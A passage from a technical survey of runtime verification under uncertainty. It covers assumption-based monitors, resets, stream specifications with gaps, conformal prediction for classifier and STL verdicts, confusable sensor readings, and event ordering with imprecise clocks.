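Tian cites an experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which 44 percent of the formulas could never receive a definite verdict, and he notes that some assumption can always make one possible. But the assumption alone may determine the verdict. An engineer who assumes that every deletion has an earlier approval, for example, gets the verdict true on every record that does not contradict the assumption, including an empty one. The engineer can check for this by running the monitor before any observation arrives. If it already returns true or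 false, the verdict comes entirely from the assumption.

The method can also test the model itself. If the requirement is "true", which every run satisfies, the monitor can return only "true" or "out of model", and the latter means that the system has departed from its model.

### Resets

After a monitor returns false, it returns false for the rest of the run, even if somebody repairs the system. Restarting the monitor would discard the information it has accumulated about the system's state. Cimatti and colleagues therefore let the user send a *reset* signal, after which the monitor evaluates the requirement from the current position but keeps the history.

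In one example, the requirement is that p never occurs and the assumption is that p occurs at most once. The verdict is unknown until p occurs and false afterwards. If the monitor is then reset, the verdict becomes true, because the assumption does not allow p to occur again. A second p would violate the assumption, and the verdict would be "out of model". A monitor restarted from scratch after the first p would return unknown, because it would have no record of that p.

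The verdict on the approval policy can depend on how the engineer writes the formula. Suppose the run is "delete, approve, delete", all events are visible, and there is a reset at the second deletion. With the past-time formula "always, if a deletion occurs, an approval occurred earlier", the verdict after the reset is true, because the monitor still has the approval stored. With the future-time formula (¬delete U approve) ∨ G ¬delete, the verdict is false, because the formula covers only events from the reset onwards, and the first of these is a deletion.

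The algorithm needs little extra work to handle a reset. The two sets differ only in the future behaviour required of their states, so their union contains every state compatible with the history, whether or not the requirement held. The algorithm takes this union, moves it one step forward, and splits the result again according to whether φ or ¬φ holds from the new position.

A monitor that is reset at every observation checks each time whether the requirement holds at the current position. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues call this *recurrent* monitoring in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*. It suits a rule such as "the robot is not too close to any object", where an operator wants an alarm at each position that breaks the rule. Their monitors also handle unknown inputs and assumptions, and can return how many steps remain before the nearest violation.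 But for requirements about an unlimited future, recurrent monitoring can need memory that grows with the length of the trace.

### What the tests of NuRV measured

The tool, NuRV, extends the model checker nuXmv. It can monitor a run directly or generate a stand-alone monitor in C, C++, Java or Common Lisp. The generated code accepts true, false or unknown for each variable, but not an observation that relates variables, such as "p or q, but not both". NuRV can also write out a monitor as a model, so nuXmv can check that the monitor is correct.

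Cimatti and colleagues report that NuRV generated Java monitors about 200 times as fast as an existing tool, RV-Monitor, and that its monitors ran two to five times as fast. No other tool supported all of NuRV's features, so their tests of assumptions compare NuRV's monitors only with each other.

Cimatti and colleagues measured the value of an assumption on 55 common requirement patterns, using 500 random traces of 50 states each. They assumed that a condition s becomes true at most twice. With this assumption, the monitors for 15 patterns reached a definite verdict earlier on at least some traces, and five of these did so on more than 50 traces. The verdict came earlier on 372 of the 500 traces for one pattern, the larger effect of the two they plot.

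Eight patterns that otherwise never receive a definite verdict could now receive one. One of them requires that every request eventually get a grant. If the system can issue grants in at most two periods and both are over, any further request will go unanswered, so the monitor can return false. Cimatti and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may look artificial. They also generated every trace to satisfy it, so the experiment does not measure how often a false assumption leads to a wrong verdict.

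### Systems with numerical variables

Binary decision diagrams can represent only finitely many states, so they cannot handle models with real-valued variables. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extends the method to such models, using a water heater as its example. The monitor observes the temperature and the switch, but not whether the heater is working or has a permanent fault. While the heater works, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step until it reaches 100. Otherwise it falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step until it reaches 0.

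The requirement is that the temperature eventually reaches 100 after each switch-on. Suppose the monitor receives temperatures of 0, 20 and 10, with the switch on at the first and third readings. Without the model, the verdict is unknown because the water might still heat up. With the model, the verdict is false, because the rise proves that the heater was working and the fall proves that it then stopped, which only a permanent fault can cause. If the temperature must reach 100 within seven steps, a temperature below 40 after four steps is already a violation, because the remaining three steps can add at most 60 degrees.

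In the simplest version of the algorithm, a model checker checks after each observation whether all runs compatible with the record satisfy the requirement, and whether all of them violate it. If both hold, no run is compatible and the record is out of model. The formula that describes the record grows with every observation, so these checks soon become slow. A second version keeps the two sets of states as formulas. After each step it removes the old values by *quantifier elimination*, which rewrites "there was some earlier value such that ..." without mentioning that value. These formulas can still grow without limit. A third version searches for a single run that shows a set is not empty, and reuses work from previous observations.

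On traces of up to 30 states, the third version was about ten times as fast as the second, which was about ten times as fast as the first once both were optimised. The third version still took 0.9 seconds to check two requirements on the heater's three readings. Cimatti and colleagues suggest planetary explorers as an application because observations from them arrive infrequently. Tian proves that monitoring under assumptions is in general as hard as model checking, so runtime verification loses some of its usual computational advantage.

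### Streams with gaps and imprecise values

Sometimes the monitor has to compute a quantity, such as an average response time, instead of a verdict. In *stream runtime verification*, a specification describes how to calculate output streams from input streams. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) extends TeSSLa, a language for writing such specifications, to inputs with gaps and imprecise values. The monitor needs the start and end of each gap and the range of each imprecise value.

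In their example, one input stream carries numbers, another carries resets, and the output is the sum of the numbers since the last reset. If the number stream has a gap, the output has a gap at the same time. When the first number after the gap, a 3, arrives, the output must have an event, but its value is unknown because the previous sum is unknown. After the next reset, the output is exact again.

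Leucker and colleagues describe a stream with gaps by its recorded events and the set of times at which the record is reliable. At any moment up to the end of the record, there is either an event, certainly no event, or a gap in which anything may have happened. An event's value can be exact, a range, or completely unknown. They define a version of each TeSSLa operator that handles these cases, then replace the operators in the specification one by one.

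For the approval policy, the engineer could specify an output for each deletion that shows whether an approval came earlier. Suppose the approval stream has a gap from time 2 to time 5 and its only recorded approval is at time 7. The output is unknown for a deletion at time 6 and true for a deletion at time 8. The verdict on the whole run stays inconclusive, but each deletion after time 7 gets a definite verdict.

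Leucker and colleagues prove that the results are sound and that each individual operator is as precise as possible. Combinations of operators can lose precision, for the same reason as "p or not p" in the first section. If a reading lies between 0 and 10 and a specification subtracts it from itself, the subtraction operator receives only two ranges and returns −10 to 10 instead of 0. They implemented the method as macros in TeSSLa, tested its overhead and accuracy on example specifications, and concluded that it is feasible.

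They avoided representing the unknown events as formulas because the formulas can grow with every input. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, use formulas but look for ways to keep them small. Their monitor gives each unknown value a symbol, turns the specification into a formula over these symbols, and solves it again as observations arrive. The monitor can therefore work out that x − x is exactly 0 even when the reading x is unknown. Assumptions are further constraints on the symbols.

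Suppose a system records payments of 4 and 3 but loses the record of a third payment, and every payment is between 0 and 5. The total is then between 7 and 12, so the system has certainly stayed within a limit of 15. If a later reading gives the total as 9, the lost payment must have been 2. A method that keeps only the range of the total could not recover that value.

Kallwies and colleagues show that for some kinds of data, including true-or-false values and linear arithmetic, the monitor can discard old observations, use a constant amount of memory and still draw every conclusion that the full record would support. In general, though, it has to handle growing sets of formulas. They tested a prototype on software for car-emissions tests and on heart-rate monitoring.

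### Hidden events in real time

Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, add time limits. They model the system as a *timed automaton*, a finite-state machine with clocks, and an observation's time can be given as an interval.

In one example, an event a must occur in the first 10 time units and an event b must not occur in the first 20. The monitor cannot observe b. The assumption is that b never occurs in the first time unit or within 10 units after an a. The monitor receives an a at time 0, another between times 6 and 7, and a third between times 15 and 16. The first a rules out b until time 10, the second until at least time 16 and the third until at least time 25. At time 16 the monitor can therefore return true without observing b or knowing exactly when the second and third a occurred.

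Experiments with an implementation built on UPPAAL, a verification tool for timed automata, showed that assumptions can help a monitor reach verdicts earlier and decide requirements about events it cannot observe. The algorithm still needs to scale better, especially for systems modeled with several automata, as a machine with many interacting parts would be.

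## A camera that is not sure what it sees

The methods for hidden variables assume that sensor readings are correct, at least to within a known range. This assumption often fails for a monitor on a self-driving car, because many of its observations come from a classifier, a program (usually a neural network) that assigns labels such as "pedestrian" to camera images. Some of the labels are wrong, and the output does not show which.

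Take the requirement that a pedestrian, once detected, stays detected for three frames. Real pedestrians do not vanish for a thirtieth of a second, so a detection that comes and goes points to a fault in the classifier. If p stands for "the classifier detects a pedestrian in this frame", the formula is:

G((¬p ∧ X p) → (X X p ∧ X X X p))

In words, whenever a detection follows a frame without one, the next two frames contain a detection too.

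### From scores to propositions

A classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1. To get a true or false value for p, the monitor compares the pedestrian score with a threshold that an engineer chose. Suppose the scores in four frames are 0.10, 0.92, 0.48 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the detection disappears in the third frame and the classifier violates the requirement, but with a threshold of 0.4 it complies.

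Once the threshold is fixed, this verdict is certain, because the requirement is about the classifier's output, all of which the monitor receives. But most safety requirements are about the street, for example that the car must brake when a pedestrian steps onto the road. For these, p has to mean that a pedestrian is there, and a detection is only evidence for p.

A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent probability that p is true only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that 90 percent of the frames with a score of 0.9 contain a pedestrian. Good accuracy doesn't show that scores are calibrated. Suppose the scores are stretched so that 0.7 becomes 0.95 and 0.3 becomes 0.05, with 0.5 left in place. The classifier's decisions and accuracy stay the same, but the old and new scores cannot both be calibrated. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) raise this objection to earlier work by Ma and colleagues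 in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, a tutorial on monitors built from neural networks. The uncertainty estimates from Ma and colleagues' networks do not match the observed error rate, so the guarantees built on them do not hold.

### Errors that come together

Even when a classifier's scores are calibrated, the probability that a requirement spanning several frames holds also depends on how the errors in those frames are related. Suppose the classifier detects a pedestrian in three successive frames and each detection is right with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, all three detections are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If the detections are always either all right or all wrong, the probability is 0.9. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, it can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. It cannot exceed 0.9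 because each detection has to be right, and it reaches 0.7 when the three errors, each with probability 0.1, never overlap.

Some requirements need only one correct observation. Suppose a classifier reads scanned forms and labels three of them as approvals before a deletion. A policy that requires approval before deletion holds if at least one of the three really is an approval.

| What has to be true | Errors independent | Errors coincide | Nothing known |
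| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three labels are right | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| At least one label is right | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 |

If the errors coincide, assuming independence is therefore cautious for the pedestrian and overconfident for the approvals. The range of possible probabilities also widens quickly as the trace gets longer. Over ten frames, all the labels are right with probability 0.35 if the errors are independent and 0.9 if they coincide. If the dependence is unknown, the probability could be zero.

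A classifier that makes an error in one frame will probably often repeat it in the next, since the two frames show almost the same scene. At thirty frames a second, it can mistake a life-size poster at a bus stop for a pedestrian thirty times in a second. The hidden Markov models described earlier can represent that a pedestrian tends to stay in view, but they treat the classifier's errors as independent given the true state. Unless the model has a state for posters, each new frame of the poster counts as fresh evidence of a pedestrian.

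### Signal temporal logic and its margin

For quantities such as distance and speed, the monitor can use the size of the measurement as well as a true or false value. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) replaces propositions with conditions of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the system's state, and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. Besides a truth value, it gives each formula a *robustness* ρ, a margin that is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. The rules are:

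- For a condition h(x) ≥ 0, ρ is h(x).
- For "not φ", ρ is the robustness of φ with its sign reversed.
- For "φ and ψ", ρ is the smaller of the two values, and for "φ or ψ" the larger.
- For "always φ" over an interval, ρ is the smallest value of φ in that interval, and for "eventually φ" the largest.

Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian and measures distances of 3.1, 2.4 and 2.8 metres. These exceed the limit by 1.1, 0.4 and 0.8 metres, and the margin is the smallest of these, 0.4 metres. If every measurement is within 0.3 metres of the truth, the verdict is certainly true, because none of the distances can have been below 2.1 metres. If the error can be 0.5 metres, the second distance may have been 1.9 metres, so the verdict is inconclusive.

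In general, a verdict is certain when the size of the margin exceeds the bound on the error. The rules only reverse signs and take the smallest or largest of several values, so if each input moves by at most e, the result also moves by at most e. When h magnifies changes in the measurement, the bound has to be multiplied by the largest factor by which h can magnify them.

The test can be inconclusive even when the verdict is certain. The formula "x ≥ 0 or x < 0" is always true, but at x = 0.1 its margin is only 0.1, so an error bound of 0.2 makes the test inconclusive. Step-by-step evaluation of formulas loses precision in the same way on "p or not p".

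The margin is also of little use for labels. Cairoli and colleagues note that the robustness of a discrete condition is arbitrary apart from its sign, and is commonly set to plus or minus infinity. An engineer could use the classifier's pedestrian score as the measurement, but nobody can state an error bound for that score the way a manufacturer can state that a distance sensor is accurate to 0.3 metres.

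### Learning the error bound from past runs

When no certain bound is available, *conformal prediction* finds one that holds with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to predictions of how a run will continue. A neural network receives the run so far and predicts the remaining states, and the monitor computes the robustness of the requirement on the predicted run. To find out how far this figure can be off, engineers set aside K complete runs for calibration and follow these steps:

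1. For each calibration run, compute R, the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. A large R means that the prediction was too optimistic.
2. Sort the K values of R.
3. Choose the permitted failure probability δ, and let C be the p-th smallest value, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.
4. During a new run, return "satisfied" if the predicted robustness is greater than C.

With 19 calibration runs and δ = 0.1, p is 18. The R of a new run is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 values, so it is at most C with probability at least 18/20. This holds for any neural network and any shape of the distribution. A poor network only makes C larger, so the monitor returns "satisfied" less often. The same steps work for measurement errors if engineers can compare the camera's distances with accurate ones in the calibration runs.

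The argument requires the new run to be *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning that every order of the K + 1 runs is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable.

The guarantee is an average over all runs and all calibration sets. With δ = 0.05, at most 5 percent of all runs receive a wrong "satisfied", but the error rate among the runs that receive "satisfied" can be much higher. If only 10 percent of runs receive it, half of those verdicts could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues point out that the probabilities are unconditional, but their theorem is easy to misread as a statement about the run at hand because it gives a probability of at least 1 − δ whenever the predicted robustness exceeds C.

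### Tests on an aircraft and a learned driver

Lindemann and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated F-16 manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. The aircraft had to stay above a minimum altitude for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05. In 96 of 100 test runs, R was at most C, close to the target of 95.

The other test used two neural networks that steer a car through a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. One had learned by imitating an expert, while the second used a control barrier function, a mathematical safety condition, learned from an expert's demonstrations. One requirement limited the car's distance from the centre of the lane. Another required the car to return close to the centre within five seconds of straying and stay there for another five. Each controller had 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs.

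| Requirement | Controller | Test runs with R at most C | Test runs without a wrong "satisfied" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay near the centre | Imitation | 95 | 99 |
| Stay near the centre | Barrier function | 95 | 100 |
| Return after straying | Imitation | 98 | 99 |
| Return after straying | Barrier function | 92 | 98 |

The count of 92 is within normal chance variation for a true rate of 95 percent. The last column includes runs for which the monitor never returned "satisfied", so it doesn't give the error rate among its "satisfied" verdicts. The monitor tracked the car's position and angle in the lane, and the errors were prediction errors. The experiment therefore supports the method for learned controllers but does not test it on mistakes in recognising objects.

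### One number per run

A single R for the whole formula does not show which part of the requirement is at risk. Lindemann and colleagues' indirect method instead finds an error bound for each future time step and computes the worst robustness within these bounds. An operator can then tell which condition may fail, and when.

The bounds must hold at all H future steps together, and the errors at different steps may be related in any way. This is the three-frame problem again, and Lindemann and colleagues solve it by allowing each step a failure probability of only δ/H. With 200 steps and δ = 0.05, that is 0.00025 per step. A finite bound then requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, and even with 5,680 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error at that step in any run. The 200 runs from CARLA were too few, so Lindemann and colleagues tested only the direct method there.

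*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids dividing δ. It divides the error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, so that late steps, which are harder to predict, do not dominate. The largest of these ratios is the run's only R. If R is at most C, the bounds hold at every step at once, however the steps depend on each other.

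### Sets of plausible labels

Conformal prediction also works for classifiers, even if their scores are not calibrated. In the version that Cairoli and colleagues describe, the strangeness of a label is 1 minus the classifier's score for that label. Engineers compute the strangeness of the correct label for each calibration example. For a new image, the *p-value* of a label is roughly the fraction of calibration examples whose strangeness is at least as high as that label's. The classifier returns every label whose p-value is above a chosen error rate ε, and this set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε.

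Suppose a new frame scores 0.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "no pedestrian". If 30 of the 99 calibration frames have a strangeness above 0.2 and two have a strangeness above 0.8, the p-values are about 0.3 for "pedestrian" and 0.02 for "no pedestrian". With ε = 0.05, the set contains only "pedestrian". With ε = 0.01, it contains both labels. With ε = 0.35, it is empty, because the frame is unlike most calibration frames whichever label it has.

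These sets can be used directly in the three-valued evaluation of formulas. A set with one label makes p true or false, and a set with both labels makes it "?". The monitor can also treat an empty set as "?", since it gives no usable answer. If three frames each have ε = 0.05, all three sets contain the correct label with probability at least 0.85, however the errors are related. The monitor therefore returns a wrong definite verdict in at most 15 percent of all cases, but, as with "satisfied" above, the share of definite verdicts that are wrong can be higher.

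Cairoli and colleagues warn that observations from one continuous sequence are not exchangeable. A thousand frames from one drive are closer to one example than to a thousand, so calibration frames should come from many separate drives. They also warn about rare labels. If pedestrians appear in 2 percent of frames, a classifier that always returns "no pedestrian" is right 98 percent of the time but misses every pedestrian. Computing each label's p-value only from calibration examples with that label fixes this by guaranteeing the error rate for pedestrians separately.

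In their own work, they use such classifiers to predict violations from the system's current state, because running a model checker during operation is usually too slow. When the state is only partly visible, the classifier receives a series of noisy measurements, since a single one may not identify the state. This extension covers only deterministic systems, and they describe partial, noisy observation of nondeterministic systems as an open problem.

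### When the road differs from the calibration runs

Zhao and colleagues study what happens when the deployed system behaves differently from the calibration runs, assuming a known upper limit on the difference. One measure of this difference is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε (here a limit on the change, not the error rate used for labels), the engineer chooses C so that a fraction 1 − δ + ε of the calibration values, rather than 1 − δ, lie at or below it, with a small adjustment for the number of runs.

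In their example, an F-16 must stay above 60 feet. They generated runs by adding random noise to one simulated flight. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. The target was 80 percent and the distance was 0.142, so C moved from about the 80th to the 94th percentile. They repeated the experiment 50 times, with 2,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs each time. The direct method reached the target only with the correction. The indirect versions reached it without the correction because their bounds were already cautious.

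The correction fails when ε is as large as δ, because no finite C is then high enough. If engineers calibrate only on daytime drives and 5 percent of later drives are at night, the total variation distance is at least 0.05, so this method cannot give a 95 percent guarantee, even if the classifier works well at night. Engineers also have to know ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing samples from both distributions, but nobody has a sample from the deployment distribution before deployment. Cairoli and colleagues mention an alternative that gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions, but it requires knowing how much more common each kind of input has become.

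### Events that look alike

Sometimes engineers know which labels a sensor confuses but not how often. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) simulate a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. Its monitor cannot always distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or alpha, beta and gamma radiation from one another. Ferrando and Malvone represent these confusions with an *indistinguishability relation*, which groups the propositions the monitor confuses.

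An ordinary monitor treats a proposition that is absent from the record as false. Their monitor replaces each group of propositions with a single one, which is true if every member of the group is true, false if every member is false, and absent if they differ. So when there is a cut but no stain, the record contains nothing about either.

In one simulated run, the rover finds gamma radiation and a cut at each of the first two barrels, then returns to base. One requirement forbids the rover to return unless it has detected gamma radiation. The ordinary monitor receives no information about the radiation type, treats this as an absence of gamma radiation, and reports a violation that did not occur. Ferrando and Malvone's monitor gives no definite verdict. It has six possible verdicts: true, false, "?", "undefined" for when the monitor can never decide, one that rules out only a future violation,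 and one that rules out only a future satisfaction. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor returns true or false, a monitor with full information would return the same.

Ferrando and Malvone's construction is not complete, however. If the rover has to find either a cut or a stain, then seeing a mark that is one or the other satisfies the requirement, even without knowing which. The construction records nothing in this case, and the verdict stays open.

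### Paying to tell them apart

The rover may be able to resolve a confusion by switching on another sensor, which uses energy. Ferrando and Malvone therefore give each group a cost and the monitor a budget. The monitor assigns each group a value, based on where its propositions appear in the formula, and chooses the most valuable groups that fit the budget. They call such a monitor *rational*. An *active* monitor chooses once, while a *reactive* monitor chooses again at regular intervals, after removing the parts of the formula that it has already settled.

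In the example, the budget is 3. Distinguishing cuts from stains uses 2, and distinguishing the kinds of radiation uses 3. The requirement is that at least one of two safety rules holds, one about cuts and the other about gamma radiation near barrels, so the monitor must find that both fail to establish a violation. An active monitor can make only one distinction within the budget and reaches no verdict. A reactive monitor distinguishes the radiation first, finds gamma radiation at a barrel, then identifies the cut and returns false. It would have missed the violation if it had used the other order. The two groups had equal value, and the monitor chose radiation only because that group has more members.

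Under the approval policy, a monitor that confuses approvals with views would need to spend resources only until it has identified the first approval or deletion.

Ferrando and Malvone also compared four ways of assigning value, using 10,000 random formulas with 100 random traces each. Relative to a baseline that treats all propositions alike, the best of the four reduced "undefined" verdicts from 3.0 to 1.7 percent. The share of true or false verdicts rose only from 45.1 to 45.3 percent. They expect the choice to matter more when the values suit a particular application, which cannot be tested with random formulas.

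## Messages time-stamped by clocks that disagree

Suppose a policy requires approval before a file is deleted. One machine grants approvals, another deletes files, and each timestamps its events with its own clock. The approval is stamped 10.2 seconds and the deletion 10.5. If each clock can be off by up to 0.2 seconds, the approval happened between 10.0 and 10.4 and the deletion between 10.3 and 10.7. These ranges overlap, so the deletion may have come first, and the verdict is inconclusive. If each clock is off by at most 0.1 seconds, the approval happened by 10.3 and the deletion no earlier than 10.4, so the run complied.

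Deadlines raise the same problem. Suppose an approval expires after 5 seconds, the recorded times are 4.8 seconds apart, and each can be off by up to 0.3 seconds. The true difference lies between 4.2 and 5.4 seconds, so the approval may or may not have expired. In general, if the recorded times differ by d and each is off by at most ε, the true difference lies between d − 2ε and d + 2ε.

The uncertainty is smaller when timestamps share the same error. Two events on one machine are timed by the same clock, so a constant error cancels out when the monitor subtracts one time from the other. The error also cancels out if the clocks of two machines are both an hour behind. To order events from different machines, the monitor needs a limit on the *skew*, the difference between two clocks at the same moment. If the skew never exceeds 0.2 seconds and no clock jumps backwards, an event timestamped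 more than 0.2 seconds after another did happen later. Checking a deadline also requires clocks that run at the right speed. Two clocks that both run 10 percent fast can agree and still record 4.8 seconds as 5.28.

Messages between the machines can establish the order of events without relying on clocks. If the approval machine notifies the file server and the server deletes the file only after the notice arrives, the approval came first, whatever the recorded times are. Lamport timestamps, counters that machines attach to their messages, capture only this kind of order, so they cannot order events on two machines that exchange no messages. Engineers can also avoid the uncertainty by making the file server wait before deleting a file until its own clock is past the approval's recorded time by more than the largest possible skew.

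Stoller's *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* uses approximately synchronised clocks to define two orderings, "definitely occurred before" and "possibly occurred before". In the first example, with errors of 0.2 seconds, each of the two events possibly occurred before the other. From these orderings he derives three ways a condition on the whole system can have held during a run: it possibly held, it definitely held, or it definitely held at a specific instant.

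The last two differ for short-lived conditions. Suppose the file store was unlocked from 10.0 to 10.1 on a clock that can be off by 0.2 seconds. It may have been unlocked as late as 10.2 or locked again as early as 9.9, so there is no instant at which it was certainly unlocked. We can tell that somebody definitely unlocked the store at some point, but not whether it was unlocked when a camera took a picture at 10.05.

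### Trusting an ordinary monitor with imprecise times

Ordinary real-time monitors treat recorded times as exact. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2014) point out that the monitors' verdicts may therefore be wrong for a system with imprecise clocks. They identify classes of formulas in a metric temporal logic for which existing monitors still allow correct conclusions about the system. Kauffman and colleagues' theory of unreliable channels similarly determines for which requirements engineers can trust an ordinary monitor.

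A short calculation shows how an ordinary monitor can give reliable answers. Take the rule that every deletion needs an approval in the 5 seconds before it, with an error of up to 0.3 seconds in each recorded time. The engineer runs the monitor twice with adjusted limits:

- In the first run, the monitor looks for an approval recorded between 0.6 and 4.4 seconds before the deletion. If there is one, the true distance was between 0 and 5 seconds, and the deletion complied.
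- In the second run, it looks for an approval recorded anywhere from 5.6 seconds before the deletion to 0.6 seconds after it. If there is none, no approval can have been in time, and the deletion broke the rule.

An approval recorded 4.8 seconds before the deletion fails the first test and passes the second, so the case is undecided. The undecided zone around each limit is 4ε wide, here 1.2 seconds. If the recorded time gaps are spread evenly, halving the clock error halves the number of undecided cases.

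For a prohibition, the two runs swap roles. If no deletion may occur within 5 seconds after somebody withdraws an approval, passing the check with the wider limit proves compliance, and failing it with the narrower limit proves a violation. The method does not work for every formula. A rule such as "the event right after an approval is a deletion" has no time limit to adjust, but a small clock error can change which event appears to come right after the approval.

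### Verdicts that late messages cannot overturn

Even exact clocks do not help with messages that are still on their way. One remedy is to store incoming messages and sort them before checking them. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, object that this can delay the report of a violation that the stored messages already prove. This article extends the 2017 method from the first section, in which the record begins as a single gap. Their algorithm updates the record in three ways:

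1. When a message reports an event, the algorithm splits the gap around it into the part before the event, the event itself and the part after.
2. When the monitor learns that nothing happened during a gap, the algorithm removes the gap.
3. When a message adds a detail about a known event, the algorithm fills it in.

Sequence numbers can provide the information for the second step. If a machine's seventh event is time-stamped 14.0 and its eighth 21.0, no other event occurred on that machine in between.

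The earlier rule requires an approval in the 5 seconds before a deletion. The first message reports a deletion at 10.5. Its verdict is unknown, because the gap before it may contain an approval. The next message reports an approval at 10.2. The algorithm immediately returns true for the deletion, although gaps remain before 10.2 and between the two events. A monitor that sorts its messages first would wait until those gaps had closed. The algorithm can return false for a deletion at 20.0 only once it has ruled out an approval between 15.0 and 20.0, but earlier gaps can stay open.

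While it waits, the algorithm stores a graph with a node for each part of the formula at each event and each gap, marked true, false or unknown. Edges connect each node to the nodes its value depends on. For example, the node for the deletion at 10.5 is connected to the nodes for every gap and event that could contain a timely approval. When a message splits a gap, the algorithm copies the gap's nodes for the new pieces. When a gap closes, the algorithm deletes that gap's nodes. Whenever a value becomes definite, the algorithm updates the nodes that depend on it, and it outputs a verdict if the whole formula becomes definite at the time of an event.

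The graph grows with the number of open gaps, and a permanently lost message can leave a gap that never closes. Basin and colleagues prove that if nothing fails and every message arrives after some finite delay, the monitor eventually reports violations and satisfactions. If messages are lost, the verdicts it reports are still correct for the recorded times, but it may never report some verdicts.

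The formulas can also refer to data. In one example, a customer who makes a transaction of more than $2,000 must not make another for three days, so the monitor has to store which customer made which transaction. Evaluating a formula on a record with gaps is PSPACE-complete if the formula refers to data, and takes polynomial time if it doesn't. The prototype handled hundreds to thousands of out-of-order events per second on a desktop computer, depending on the formula.

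The algorithm does not always return a verdict as early as possible. For example, no run can satisfy the formula "always, p holds now and fails at some time", yet the algorithm returns false only after a message reports that p was false. A strictly complete monitor would return false as soon as it received a report of a single event. To do this for every formula, it would have to recognise all formulas that no run can satisfy, which no algorithm can do for metric temporal logic. Basin and colleagues therefore prove a weaker kind of completeness, that the monitor returns every definite verdict obtained by evaluating the formula part by part with Kleene's rules.

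They also caution that, because clocks have limited accuracy, the verdicts might hold only for the times in the messages. If the approval is stamped 10.2 and the deletion 10.5, the algorithm returns true, and no later message can change this. With clock errors of 0.2 seconds, the deletion may still have come first, so this final verdict may be wrong. Running the algorithm with the narrower and wider limits described above would give verdicts that are final and hold for the true times.

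### Events grouped into frames

Some recorders save only part of the order of events. In *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, Wang, Ayoub and colleagues study the recorder from the first section, which was proposed for medical devices and is similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It saves changes to a device's variables in frames. Some variables change at most once per frame. For others, the recorder divides the frame into time slots and notes the slot of each change. For a third kind, it stores only the order of that variable's own changes.

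Time slots can reduce the number of possible orders of changes within a frame. In one set of tests, each frame could contain one change to a first variable and up to four changes to each of two others. A full frame would have 630 possible orders if only the order of changes to each variable were known, but has 144 with four time slots.

For each possible order within a frame, their algorithm evaluates every part of the formula, starting from the values at the end of the previous frame. A part is true if it is true for all the orders, false if it is false for all of them, and otherwise unknown. The algorithm carries only these values into the next frame, so it doesn't have to list the possible traces of the whole run, and the work adds up from frame to frame instead of multiplying.

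The tests measured how long results stayed inconclusive, as well as how many were. Of 25,000 pairs of a formula and a trace, 7,129 were inconclusive after at least one frame, and 3,660 of these, about half, stayed inconclusive from then until the end of the trace. This happened most often with rules about what must hold between two events.

Some of this uncertainty is avoidable, because Kleene's rules ignore any connection between the two halves of an "or". Wang and colleagues suggest storing, for each part of the formula, the set of event orders in which it holds.

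For the approval policy, if the first approval and the first deletion fall in the same frame and nothing shows which came first, no later frame can settle the verdict. If they fall in different frames, their order is certain, because frames do not overlap. Separate clocks do not divide events this way, because an event's range of possible times can overlap those of its neighbours on either side. Wang and colleagues leave rules with time limits to future work, since a frame's time is only the time at which the recorder saved it.

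### Solving for the true times

*Partial synchrony* is the middle case between machines with perfectly matched clocks and machines with no usable clocks. A synchronisation protocol such as NTP keeps the difference between any two clocks within a known limit. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) uses this assumption and an SMT solver, a program that takes a list of constraints on unknown values and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist.

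For the approval policy, the unknowns are the true times a of the approval and d of the deletion. With errors of up to 0.2 seconds, the constraints are:

10.0 ≤ a ≤ 10.4 and 10.3 ≤ d ≤ 10.7

We then ask the solver whether d < a is possible. It is, for example with a = 10.4 and d = 10.3. A compliant order is also possible, so the verdict is inconclusive. If clock errors are at most 0.1 seconds, d < a has no solution and the verdict is true. We can add other knowledge as constraints, for example that each machine's events keep their recorded order or that no message arrives before it is sent.

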